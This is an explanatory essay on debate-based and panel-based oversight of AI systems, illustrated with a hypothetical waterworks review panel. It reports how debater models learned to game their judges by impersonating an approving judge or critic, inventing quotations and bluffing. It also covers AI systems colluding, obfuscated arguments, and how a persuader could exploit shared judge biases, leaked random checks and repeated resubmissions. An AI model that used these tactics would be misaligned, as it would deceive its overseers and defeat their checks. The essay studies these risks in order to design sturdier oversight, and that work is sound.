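Even equally skilled debaters can benefit from a judge's errors. Liu and colleagues had people judge debates between AI systems. In most of these debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a bias.

The debates used four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers had found that person the most suspicious. Each side described the scene, made its case and wrote a rebuttal. Both debaters had instructions to use only facts from the story, so they could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

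The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's case and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- The anchoring style changed where information the judge had already seen came up in the argument.
- The verbose style was longer and added another supporting reason.
- The fallacious style used bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- The jargon style used technical or legal language that added nothing of substance.

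Each style appeared on both sides of every story, in two versions. With one unaltered debate per story, this made 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty. They received $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct answer.

On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The results for individual styles were much less certain.

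| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and there was no evidence that the styles differed in strength. The experiment therefore supports a general effect of slanted presentation but doesn't show which style a panel should guard against.

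The way the researchers selected debates may have made the effect larger. Six AI models judged each slanted debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version. The 8.6 points come from arguments that had already moved at least one AI model, so they are a poor guide to slanted arguments in general. But a persuader that can test its drafts on AI models could select its arguments the same way.

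The design probably also worked against the opponent, because when the researchers slanted one side, they left the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent therefore never replied to the slanted version and could not point out that a technical phrase was meaningless or that a choice was false. An opponent able to respond to it might have reduced the effect.

When asked after their verdict, only 30% of judges correctly identified the slanted side, and only 11% identified the style. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the slant may have protected them, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have found it easier to call that side biased.

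Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than when that accuser spoke second (41%), so the first speaker won about 60% of the time either way. However, each story had a fixed order, and with only four stories the difference may partly reflect how hard each one was. If the two groups were about equal in size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall after hearing the debates, hardly better than guessing on these deliberately difficult pairs of suspects.

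Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a panel could test a rubric item requiring judges to name the evidence behind their verdict before they vote.

The researchers prescribed the styles, so the debaters did not learn them by trial and error or tailor them to each reader. When a rule confined both sides to true facts, the styles still had a modest influence. In the simple model, 8.6 points equals about 0.35 in log odds for an evenly balanced case. If truth adds 1 to the honest side's log odds and only the liar uses these styles, the honest side's chance of winning falls from 73% to 66%. If both sides use them equally well, it returns to 73%, but then the honest debater has to use jargon and fallacies too.

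### Opponents that learn to win

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, at Google DeepMind, studied debaters that do adapt. In their August 2026 experiments, a model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems while a fixed, weaker AI judge decided its reward. Except in one comparison, the researchers used an answer key only to measure progress.

In the one-sided format, a solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The two-sided format added a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solver. One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

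Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training continued. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's performance held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline is more valuable than this small gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

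The solver's tricks in the one-sided format were crude. In its comments, it pretended to be the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It answered 128, which assumes that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, and added remarks from an imaginary critic who found the logic sound. The judge accepted the answer. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 could also be typed later in the afternoon or could have been typed before lunch, and a real critic would have had a reason to mention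 those cases.

The critic also learned bad habits. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. It found real gaps in the reasoning, but it also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. In early experiments with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

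Limits of 50 to 150 words on the critique prevented this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. But a critic with only 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Their model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training, which may explain part of the difference.

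The two players were the same model, and so equally capable, but the contest was still unbalanced. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's lead to its reading the solution before writing. In the detective debates, however, speaking first seemed to help. These results don't contradict each other, because the second speakers in the detective debates had not adapted to the slanted text and the judges were people. But given both results, a panel can't assume that speaking last always helps the same side.

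In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply. This partly resolves the waterworks panel's dilemma over late objections, since a right of reply is more valuable when the critic may be bluffing and the judges can't check.

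The researchers used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to identify correct and incorrect solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. Recognising a false answer was therefore easier than refuting it in front of this judge, which bears directly on the claim from 2018.

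The experiments also suggest that a judge's weaknesses carry over from case to case. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at winning the judge's approval transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. This may be because a judge makes the same kinds of error on many questions, while every problem needs its own mathematics. A system that had learned what impressed the waterworks panel last year could use that knowledge on a completely different schedule.

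Debate also assumes that both systems are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned AI systems could collude to fool the judge. If the waterworks bought both systems from one developer that profits when the panel adopts schedules, the second system might not argue very hard.

### When a weak judge can use a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the solver. The critic was not trained to win, and neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

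Elasky and colleagues scored each judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how well it recognised correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false rejection rate barely changed. That would suit the waterworks, where accepting an unsafe schedule is the more serious mistake.

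In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The researchers examined a sample of correct verdicts and found that judges in these pairings did their own checking at least 91% of the time when a critic was present.

In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic seems to have made the judge less careful. Among its correct verdicts, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the models that benefited were also the stronger ones, so general ability may explain part of the result.

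Letting the two sides continue after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later exchanges 94% to 99% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's weakened judge benefited from a reply, but it faced a critic that had learned to bluff. An untrained critic probably gives the solver less to correct.

A panel could check both conditions before relying on an opponent. It could use old proposals whose results are now known to test whether the opponent finds flaws more often than the judges do alone. It could then see whether the judges test the opponent's objections or just repeat them. The panel would need to repeat these checks as the systems changed. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on four kinds of oversight game, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every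 method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent can only point out a flaw it can find. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false, but neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the step where the argument goes wrong.

One way to build such an argument is to spread an error across many steps. Suppose water leaves the plant with 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, passes through 50 stretches of pipe and must reach the last house with at least 0.2. The first system claims that each stretch removes 1% of the chlorine, which would leave 0.30 milligrams. The true loss is 2%, which leaves 0.18. If nobody can measure the loss in a single stretch to within one percentage point, the opponent can't show that any of the 50 figures is wrong, although together they make an unsafe schedule look safe.

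The problem also arises when only one step is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether a number is prime. For instance, a dishonest debater might claim that 8,051, which is 83 times 97, is prime. If it were not prime, it would have a divisor between 2 and 89, so the debater splits those numbers into eleven ranges of eight and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Ten of these claims are true, but the claim about 82 to 89 is false, and an opponent can discover this with a little arithmetic.

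If we replace 8,051 with a 600-digit product of two huge primes, a computer can quickly establish that the new number is not prime, but no known method can find its divisors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent knows that one of the claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which. If the rules require it to challenge a single claim, it will probably choose a true one and lose.

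A debater with a weak case therefore has a reason to steer the discussion toward confusing topics. At the waterworks, it would rather discuss 50 stretches of pipe than one flood. If the judges reject every complicated argument, they may reject a sound schedule, since that may also depend on 50 stretches of pipe. If they accept whatever the opponent fails to refute, they will accept the false argument.

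Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose different rules, called prover-estimator debate. The prover still divides its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, now called the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one, which may be impossible. In the example with eleven ranges, an estimator that knows one claim is false, but not which one, could give each a probability of about 91%. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates. If the prover can't identify the false claim either, it has no reliable way to pick an estimate that is wrong in its favour. The estimator can therefore protect itself by being honest about its uncertainty.

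This guarantee assumes that the two sides have comparable computing power, because a prover that could find the error when the estimator could not would know which estimates to challenge. It also assumes that someone judges the small claims correctly when the debate reaches them.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover divides a true claim into a thousand true steps. A dishonest estimator could give each step a probability of 99.9%. It would be hard to show that any one figure was too low, but if the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all thousand are true is only about 37%. The honest prover would lose, so it needs an argument that doesn't depend on so many steps all being right.

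The chlorine calculation fails this test, because changing the loss in each stretch by one percentage point reverses the verdict. The panel could ask for evidence that is less sensitive to small changes. For example, the waterworks could run the new schedule on an isolated section of the network and measure the chlorine at the last tap. Neither system would then have to argue about the 50 stretches in between.

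## Whether a panel is harder to persuade than one judge

Most of the debate experiments ended with a single judge's verdict, but the waterworks requires two votes out of three, in the hope that an argument that misleads the engineer will fail with the doctor. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is right more often than one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. By the same theorem, if a persuader can make each voter wrong more often than not, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

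### Three independent judges

Suppose the system has a 30% chance of persuading each of three judges to accept an unsound proposal, independently of the others. The chance that two particular judges accept and the third refuses is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3%. There are three such pairs, and all three judges accept 2.7% of the time, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If the chance with each judge is 60%, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

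| Votes needed to accept | Unsound proposal, 0.3 chance with each judge | Unsound proposal, 0.6 chance with each judge | Sound proposal, 0.8 chance with each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| All three | 2.7% | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| Five of nine | 9.9% | 73.3% | 98.0% |
| All nine | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 13.4% |

A majority vote weakens a persuader who usually fails and strengthens one who usually succeeds. A panel that must agree unanimously is harder for the strong persuader to sway, but it rejects almost half of the sound proposals.

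If half of all proposals are sound and both kinds of error are equally bad, majority voting is the best of the three-judge rules against the weaker persuader. It errs in 16% of cases, compared with 25% for one judge. Against the stronger persuader the differences are small, with one judge erring in 40% of cases, a majority in 38% and a unanimous panel in 35%. The majority does slightly better than one judge because it accepts more sound proposals.

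False acceptance matters more to the waterworks. If it is five times as bad as false rejection, the average loss per proposal against the stronger persuader is 1.67 units for a majority panel and 0.78 for a unanimous one. Rejecting every proposal would bring the loss down to 0.5, so neither panel would be worth convening.

### An argument that works on everyone

These figures change if the judges share a weakness. If one argument exploits a bias that all three have, they accept or reject it together, and the panel is wrong exactly as often as one judge under either voting rule.

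Suppose each judge accepts 30% of unsound proposals, and half of those acceptances come from arguments that work on everyone. A panel of three judges who must all agree then accepts 15.5% of unsound proposals, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. Adding judges can't bring the figure below 15%.

A persuader that knows the voting rule can also choose which weakness to exploit. Suppose one argument convinces each judge independently 45% of the time, and another convinces all three judges 40% of the time and none of them otherwise. The persuader would use the first argument on a single judge or on a panel that decides by majority, where it works 42.5% of the time. If the panel must be unanimous, the first argument works only 9% of the time, so the persuader would switch to the second. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority therefore lowers its success rate only from 42.5% to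 40%. On a human panel, arguments of the second kind might include the slanted styles that Liu and colleagues tested in debates, if most people have the biases those styles exploit.

Shared weaknesses can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a proposal is sound than a split vote. In the mixed case, if half of the proposals are sound and each sound one convinces each judge independently with probability 0.8, a proposal that all three judges accept has a 77% chance of being sound, while one that passes by two votes to one has an 85% chance. With fully independent judges, the figures would be 95% and 67%. This reversal depends on sound proposals convincing the judges independently, which may be unrealistic when the evidence is very clear.

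In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan develops a similar idea for courts and committees that someone has captured. If the captor forces the members to agree, consensus becomes a sign of capture, and the best defence is a rule against convicting by consensus. Dewan argues that a different defence is needed when the captor packs a court with enough loyal members to control the outcome while others dissent openly. A persuader that wins two judges and ignores the third resembles the packed court, and a rule against unanimous verdicts would not catch it.

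### Shared errors among AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent AI judges are. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators gave.

If the nine models had made errors independently, a majority of them would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

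Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the main test r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

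Other panels show the same overlap to different degrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labelling for online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a panel gains more from adding a judge from a new family than from giving an existing model a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members.

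*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found almost no gain from combining the best small models. Of all ten three-model juries that the five best judges could form, the best scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. These judges had a reference answer to check against, which the waterworks lacks.

Nobody was trying to mislead the judges in these tests, so the correlations describe their ordinary mistakes. A persuader could choose the cases where the judges' mistakes are most correlated, and an estimate based on the average correlation would then overstate the panel's protection. Human panels may start out more independent. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the same measure put the human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

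### Convincing one member first

So far the judges have all received the same message at the same time. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study a sponsor who chooses which committee members to inform and in what order. The sponsor tries to start a "persuasion cascade" by convincing key members whose approval will sway the rest.

The working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), analyses two members who must both approve a sponsor's project. Each will gain or lose from the project but doesn't know which. The sponsor can give a member a report, and a member who makes the effort to study it learns whether she will gain or lose. She can also approve or reject the project without studying a report.

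Suppose the gain and the loss are both 1 and studying the report reduces a member's payoff by 0.1. The engineer has a 45% chance of gaining, the doctor has a 40% chance, and there is a 30% chance that both gain. Neither would approve the project without reading the report. If both study it, the project passes 30% of the time.

The system does better by showing the report only to the engineer, who studies it and approves 45% of the time. When he approves, the doctor's chance of gaining rises to 0.30/0.45, or 67%, and she approves without seeing the report. The two-member panel is now exactly as easy to persuade as the engineer alone. The doctor loses in a third of the cases where the project passes.

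The system did not lie here, and the doctor drew the right conclusion from the engineer's approval. She would have preferred to study the report, so a protocol that sends it to everyone restores the 30% figure. But if the effort of studying it were set at 0.35, she would study it when deciding alone and approve without reading it once she knew the engineer had approved. Making her study the report is harder than sending it to her, though requiring written reasons for each rubric score might help.

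*Consensus building* also shows that giving more people a veto can make a project easier to pass, even when every member is initially reluctant. This runs against the usual argument for unanimity. A doctor who thinks a project too unpromising to be worth reading will reject it if she decides alone. But if the system must also persuade an engineer with similar interests who is willing to read, his approval may change her mind.

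### Winning different majorities

A persuader can exploit a majority rule even when everyone sees the same evidence. In *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician who wants a proposal approved and knows how many votes it needs designs a test of it. The voters see the test's design and result before they vote.

In their opening example, there are three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two each lose 1. Without a test, every voter expects to lose 0.3 and rejects the proposal. If a test fully reveals the situation, the two losers reject it. The politician therefore chooses a test that reveals only one of the losers. The other two voters each have an even chance of being the winner, so they expect to gain 0.05 and vote to accept. The proposal always passes, so before the test every voter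 expects to lose 0.3.

The voters' interests don't have to conflict this sharply. Suppose 20% of the schedules that reach the waterworks are sound, 40% fail in floods and 40% fail in heatwaves. A sound schedule is worth 1 to every judge, and nobody wants one that fails. But a schedule that fails in floods is worth -1 to the engineer and -3 to the doctor, while one that fails in heatwaves is worth -3 to the engineer and -1 to the doctor. Either is worth -1 to the finance officer.

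Under majority rule, the system can arrange two favourable test results. One covers half of the sound schedules and an equal number that fail in floods, which is just enough to persuade the engineer and the finance officer. The other covers the remaining sound schedules and an equal number that fail in heatwaves, which persuades the doctor and the finance officer. Under unanimity, each favourable result has to persuade all three judges.

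| Rule | Accepted schedules that are unsound | Engineer's average payoff | Doctor's average payoff | Finance officer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 50% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| All three | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

All three judges do better under unanimity, and the panel still accepts every sound schedule. In the earlier calculation with independent judges, a panel that had to be unanimous rejected almost half of the sound proposals. The results differ because that calculation fixed the system's chance of persuading each judge, whereas here the system responds to the stricter rule by commissioning a more informative test.

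Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which voters prefer a stricter rule. Suppose a majority would reject the proposal without a test. If the voters all rank the possible situations in the same order from best to worst, most of them do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under a simple majority. If they would also agree on the verdict once they knew the truth, unanimity is at least as good for every voter as any other rule. Without that agreement, a very strict rule can reject the proposal more often than some of them would like.

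A panel could instead promise to reject any proposal that is not backed by a fully informative test. Alonso and Câmara point out that a majority would want to break this promise after a very informative but imperfect test. It is easier to hold a panel to a voting rule than to such a promise.

All of this assumes that the judges know exactly what each test can show. If the engineer mistakes a vague flood test for a decisive one, the system has no reason to commission a better test.

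A persuader has more options if it can write to each judge separately. Chan, Li and Wang (2015) find that its best private messages under majority rule are correlated and produce several different winning coalitions, and that a voter can't tell from her own message which coalition she is in. Such messages weaken a panel, although private votes can protect one. The waterworks should give all three judges the same documents and forbid the system from contacting them individually.

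### What panels did in experiments

Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges who had read arguments from AI systems assigned to defend particular answers. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides in three turns of at most 100 words each.

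Individual judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, judges became more confident while their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished about nine points higher.

Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence did best among the group procedures, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%. Carro and colleagues calculated both results from answers that people had given individually.

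The individual judges in the combined data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and majority voting raised that by only about one point. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 66.7% of the time by majority vote. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy. Among people who discussed the question with two AI systems, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

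Weighting votes by confidence worked because confident judges tended to be right. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. A persuader that can make people confident in a wrong answer would benefit from this rule. One judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two judges at 40, so the persuader might need to convince only the engineer. The consultancy result suggests that a one-sided argument can make judges confident in a wrong answer.

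AI judges gained less. When Carro and colleagues gave them no background belief, a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In half of the AI panels, most judges were instructed to hold a false background belief, and voting mostly preserved the majority's view. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

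Requiring consensus reduced accuracy most in panels whose majority held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Even without that requirement, minority judges in panels of identical models switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Panel | Minority judges who abandoned a right answer | Minority judges who abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
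| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The effect of mixing models was statistically clear only with seven judges. In those panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion harmed small models. Every group they tested ended up less accurate than its strongest member alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 points in the groups they describe. They suggest that a judge who had been right can adopt another judge's confident but wrong verdict.

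Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters, which also had to defend whatever answer they were assigned. A persuader that knew two of the three judges shared a mistaken belief could build its case on that belief and ignore the third judge. The experiment therefore measures how panels handle arguments that aren't tailored to their members. It also didn't expose them to repeated attempts by a persuader that adjusts to their reactions.

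### Which differences between judges help

Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for diverse juries in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a jury whose members make different errors may reduce that risk. A larger jury does not help if most of its members share a bias. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury has to be reliable on the claims a debater can steer it towards, not just on average, because a dishonest debater will pick claims the jury is likely to misjudge.

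The evidence for diversity is encouraging but limited. In the mixed panels, Carro and colleagues changed both the models and the personal backgrounds the judges had to adopt, so either change could explain the benefit. They did not test voting in mixed panels, although voting was the better procedure everywhere else.

How much diversity a panel needs depends on its voting rule. Suppose the judges are an engineer, a finance officer and a doctor, and all but the doctor are easily swayed by long documents. Under majority rule, a long document can still win approval with two votes, so at least two of the three judges must be immune to an argument to protect the panel from it. If approval must be unanimous, one immune judge is enough, but any one judge can also block a sound proposal.

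Diversity can also help the persuader. In the example with floods and heatwaves, the system won by exploiting how differently failures affected the engineer and the doctor. A panel should therefore consist of judges who make different mistakes but want the same outcome. At the waterworks, an engineer who trained elsewhere and cares just as much about safe water would probably add more protection than someone from another department whose budget depends on the savings.

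## What knowledge of the rules adds, and how to test for it

To win different majorities with its flood and heatwave tests, the system needed to know more than the voting rule. It also had to know how much the engineer and the doctor each feared the two kinds of failure. "Knowing the protocol" can therefore mean several things:

- knowing the rule, which at the waterworks means the rubric, the order of the steps and the number of votes required
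- knowing how the judges have reacted so far, from their questions, scores and verdicts on this proposal or earlier ones
- knowing the outcome of a random draw, such as which claims the laboratory will check or who will be devil's advocate.

The panel has to publish most of the rule so that honest applicants can prepare. It can reveal less about its reactions, although rejected applicants will want reasons. It can keep the result of a draw secret by holding the draw late.

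### Nine AI judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested how well AI judges hold to a verdict when someone argues with them. The researchers asked nine models from four companies seven questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer was safe or whether a machine had written a text. The judges answered each question twice, once with a binary verdict and once on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 14 tasks. On the scale, only a move of two points or more counted as a change.

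Each judge first gave a verdict without pressure. A challenger then argued for the opposite verdict for up to ten turns. Four scripts each repeated one tactic: asking whether the judge was sure, giving a counterargument, crediting the counterargument to an expert, or claiming that three independent reviewers all disagreed with the judge. A fifth script used the four tactics in random order. In the last condition, another AI model wrote each message after reading the judging instructions, the item and the conversation so far.

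Verdicts changed 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62% to 91% of the time under this adaptive persuader. The second range is higher than a single persuader would achieve, because three models tried to persuade the judge on every item and the researchers counted a change if any of them succeeded. On average, judges facing one adaptive persuader still held about half of their verdicts after ten turns.

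| Pressure | Two-way verdicts changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Five-point scores changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| The four tactics in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
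| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The adaptive persuader had little advantage at first. The paper describes its opening turn as comparable to the first three scripts, though the table puts it somewhat ahead of those three and behind the invented reviewers. The persuader did better than every script only later in the conversation.

This doesn't show how much the persuader gained from knowing the rule, because it always had both the judging instructions and the judge's replies. The timing of its success offers some evidence, though. Its first message, written after it had read the instructions and the judge's explanation, did no better than a crude claim about three reviewers. Most of its success came after it had seen how the judge answered.

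Some of that later success may have come from variety rather than from adapting to the judge's replies. The script that mixed tactics at random did not use the replies, yet it gained about 15 percentage points between the first turn and the tenth on both kinds of task. The adaptive persuader gained 24 points on two-way verdicts and 34 on the scale. Testing a version that had to write ten different messages without seeing any replies would separate the effect of variety from that of adapting.

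Either way, a limit on turns would help with judges like these. Averaged over the two kinds of task, an adaptive persuader would change about 20% of verdicts with a single message and about 50% over ten turns. The waterworks could accept one document and keep its scores private until the decision is final. If it allows a reply to the devil's advocate, it could allow exactly one. A turn limit wouldn't stop a persuader from inventing reviewers, which did most of its damage in the first message. To stop that, the panel needs a rule that an endorsement counts only if a judge has confirmed it with the person who supposedly gave it.

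The experiment also supports the complaint that protocols pass the wrong tests. When the researchers repeated a question, added meaningless text or reversed the order of two arguments, each judge changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable in these tests, at 2%, but it was the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure, at 44%, so a judge's consistency in such tests is a poor guide to how it will behave when someone is trying to persuade it.

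Disagreement between judges was a better warning sign. The less the nine models agreed in their first verdicts on an item, the more often pressure later changed those verdicts, with an average rank correlation of about 0.59. A panel that splits on its private vote might therefore seek new evidence instead of hearing more argument.

The researchers did not put human judges through the same conversations, so these results may not carry over to people. People might resist better than AI models because they can get annoyed, become suspicious of someone who never concedes a point, or end the conversation. But they might instead do worse, because they can get tired and give in. People and models do find some of the same items difficult, since the models gave way more often on safety items where human annotators had disagreed.

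The researchers also chose hard cases. In a random sample of items from one of the safety tasks, the scripts changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% in the harder sample. The adaptive result was 70%, almost the same as in the harder sample, again counting success by any of the three persuaders. This suggests that the adaptive persuaders did not depend on borderline cases, at least for this task.

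### When the persuader knows the draw

A random check can hold up against a persuader that knows the rule perfectly. Suppose a proposal contains ten claims, the waterworks pays a laboratory to check three of them at random, and a check always exposes a false claim. If one claim is false, the laboratory misses it 70% of the time, because it checks only three of the ten. If three are false, the laboratory misses them all only when it picks three of the seven true claims. That happens in 35 of the 120 possible choices, or 29% of the time.

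These figures still hold if the system knows that the laboratory will check three claims, but not if it knows which three, because it can then keep its false claims among the other seven.

| False claims | System knows none of the checks | Knows one | Knows two | Knows all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| 3 | 29% | 42% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 17% | 38% | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | 3% | 13% | 100% |

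Even a partial leak matters, because a system that needs three false claims more than doubles its chance of success if it knows two of the checks.

The system can learn which claims will be checked even if nobody tells it. If the laboratory needs two weeks' notice for a flood test, its bookings may reveal which claims were drawn. If the engineer picks the claims himself and always includes the cheapest one to check, the system can learn his habit from earlier cases. So besides choosing the checks after the proposal arrives, the panel should draw them by lot and refuse any later changes to the claims.

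The panel should also limit resubmissions. If the system can try again with three false claims and a new draw each time, its chance of getting through at least once rises from 29% on one attempt to 64% over three and 82% over five. The panel can avoid this by checking all ten claims in the next submission after it finds a false one.

The table also shows that random checks are weak when a single false claim about floods is enough to make an unsafe schedule look safe. The system then succeeds 70% of the time without knowing anything about the draw. The panel could check the flood claim every time and choose its other checks at random, or it could ask for the raw readings behind the flood claim, which are harder to fake.

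### Assuming that the other side knows the method

Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows their methods. The 19th-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. A key is a small secret that users can easily replace, whereas a new cipher takes years to design and test.

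For the waterworks, the draw is the closest thing to a key. The panel can make a new draw for every proposal, and knowing an old one doesn't help the system. The rubric and the voting rule are part of the method. The panel should assume that the system knows them, even if the panel hasn't published them, because past verdicts will reveal much of their content.

The comparison fails for the judges, because a new draw doesn't erase what the system has learned about them, such as what the doctor fears or what impresses the engineer. Drawing from a larger pool could help, but only with weaknesses that the people in the pool don't share. A secret key also protects a well-designed cipher almost completely, while a secret draw still leaves the system a 29% chance of succeeding with three false claims.

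Machine-learning researchers have had similar trouble, since many published defences that looked strong in their designers' tests failed once attackers adapted to them.

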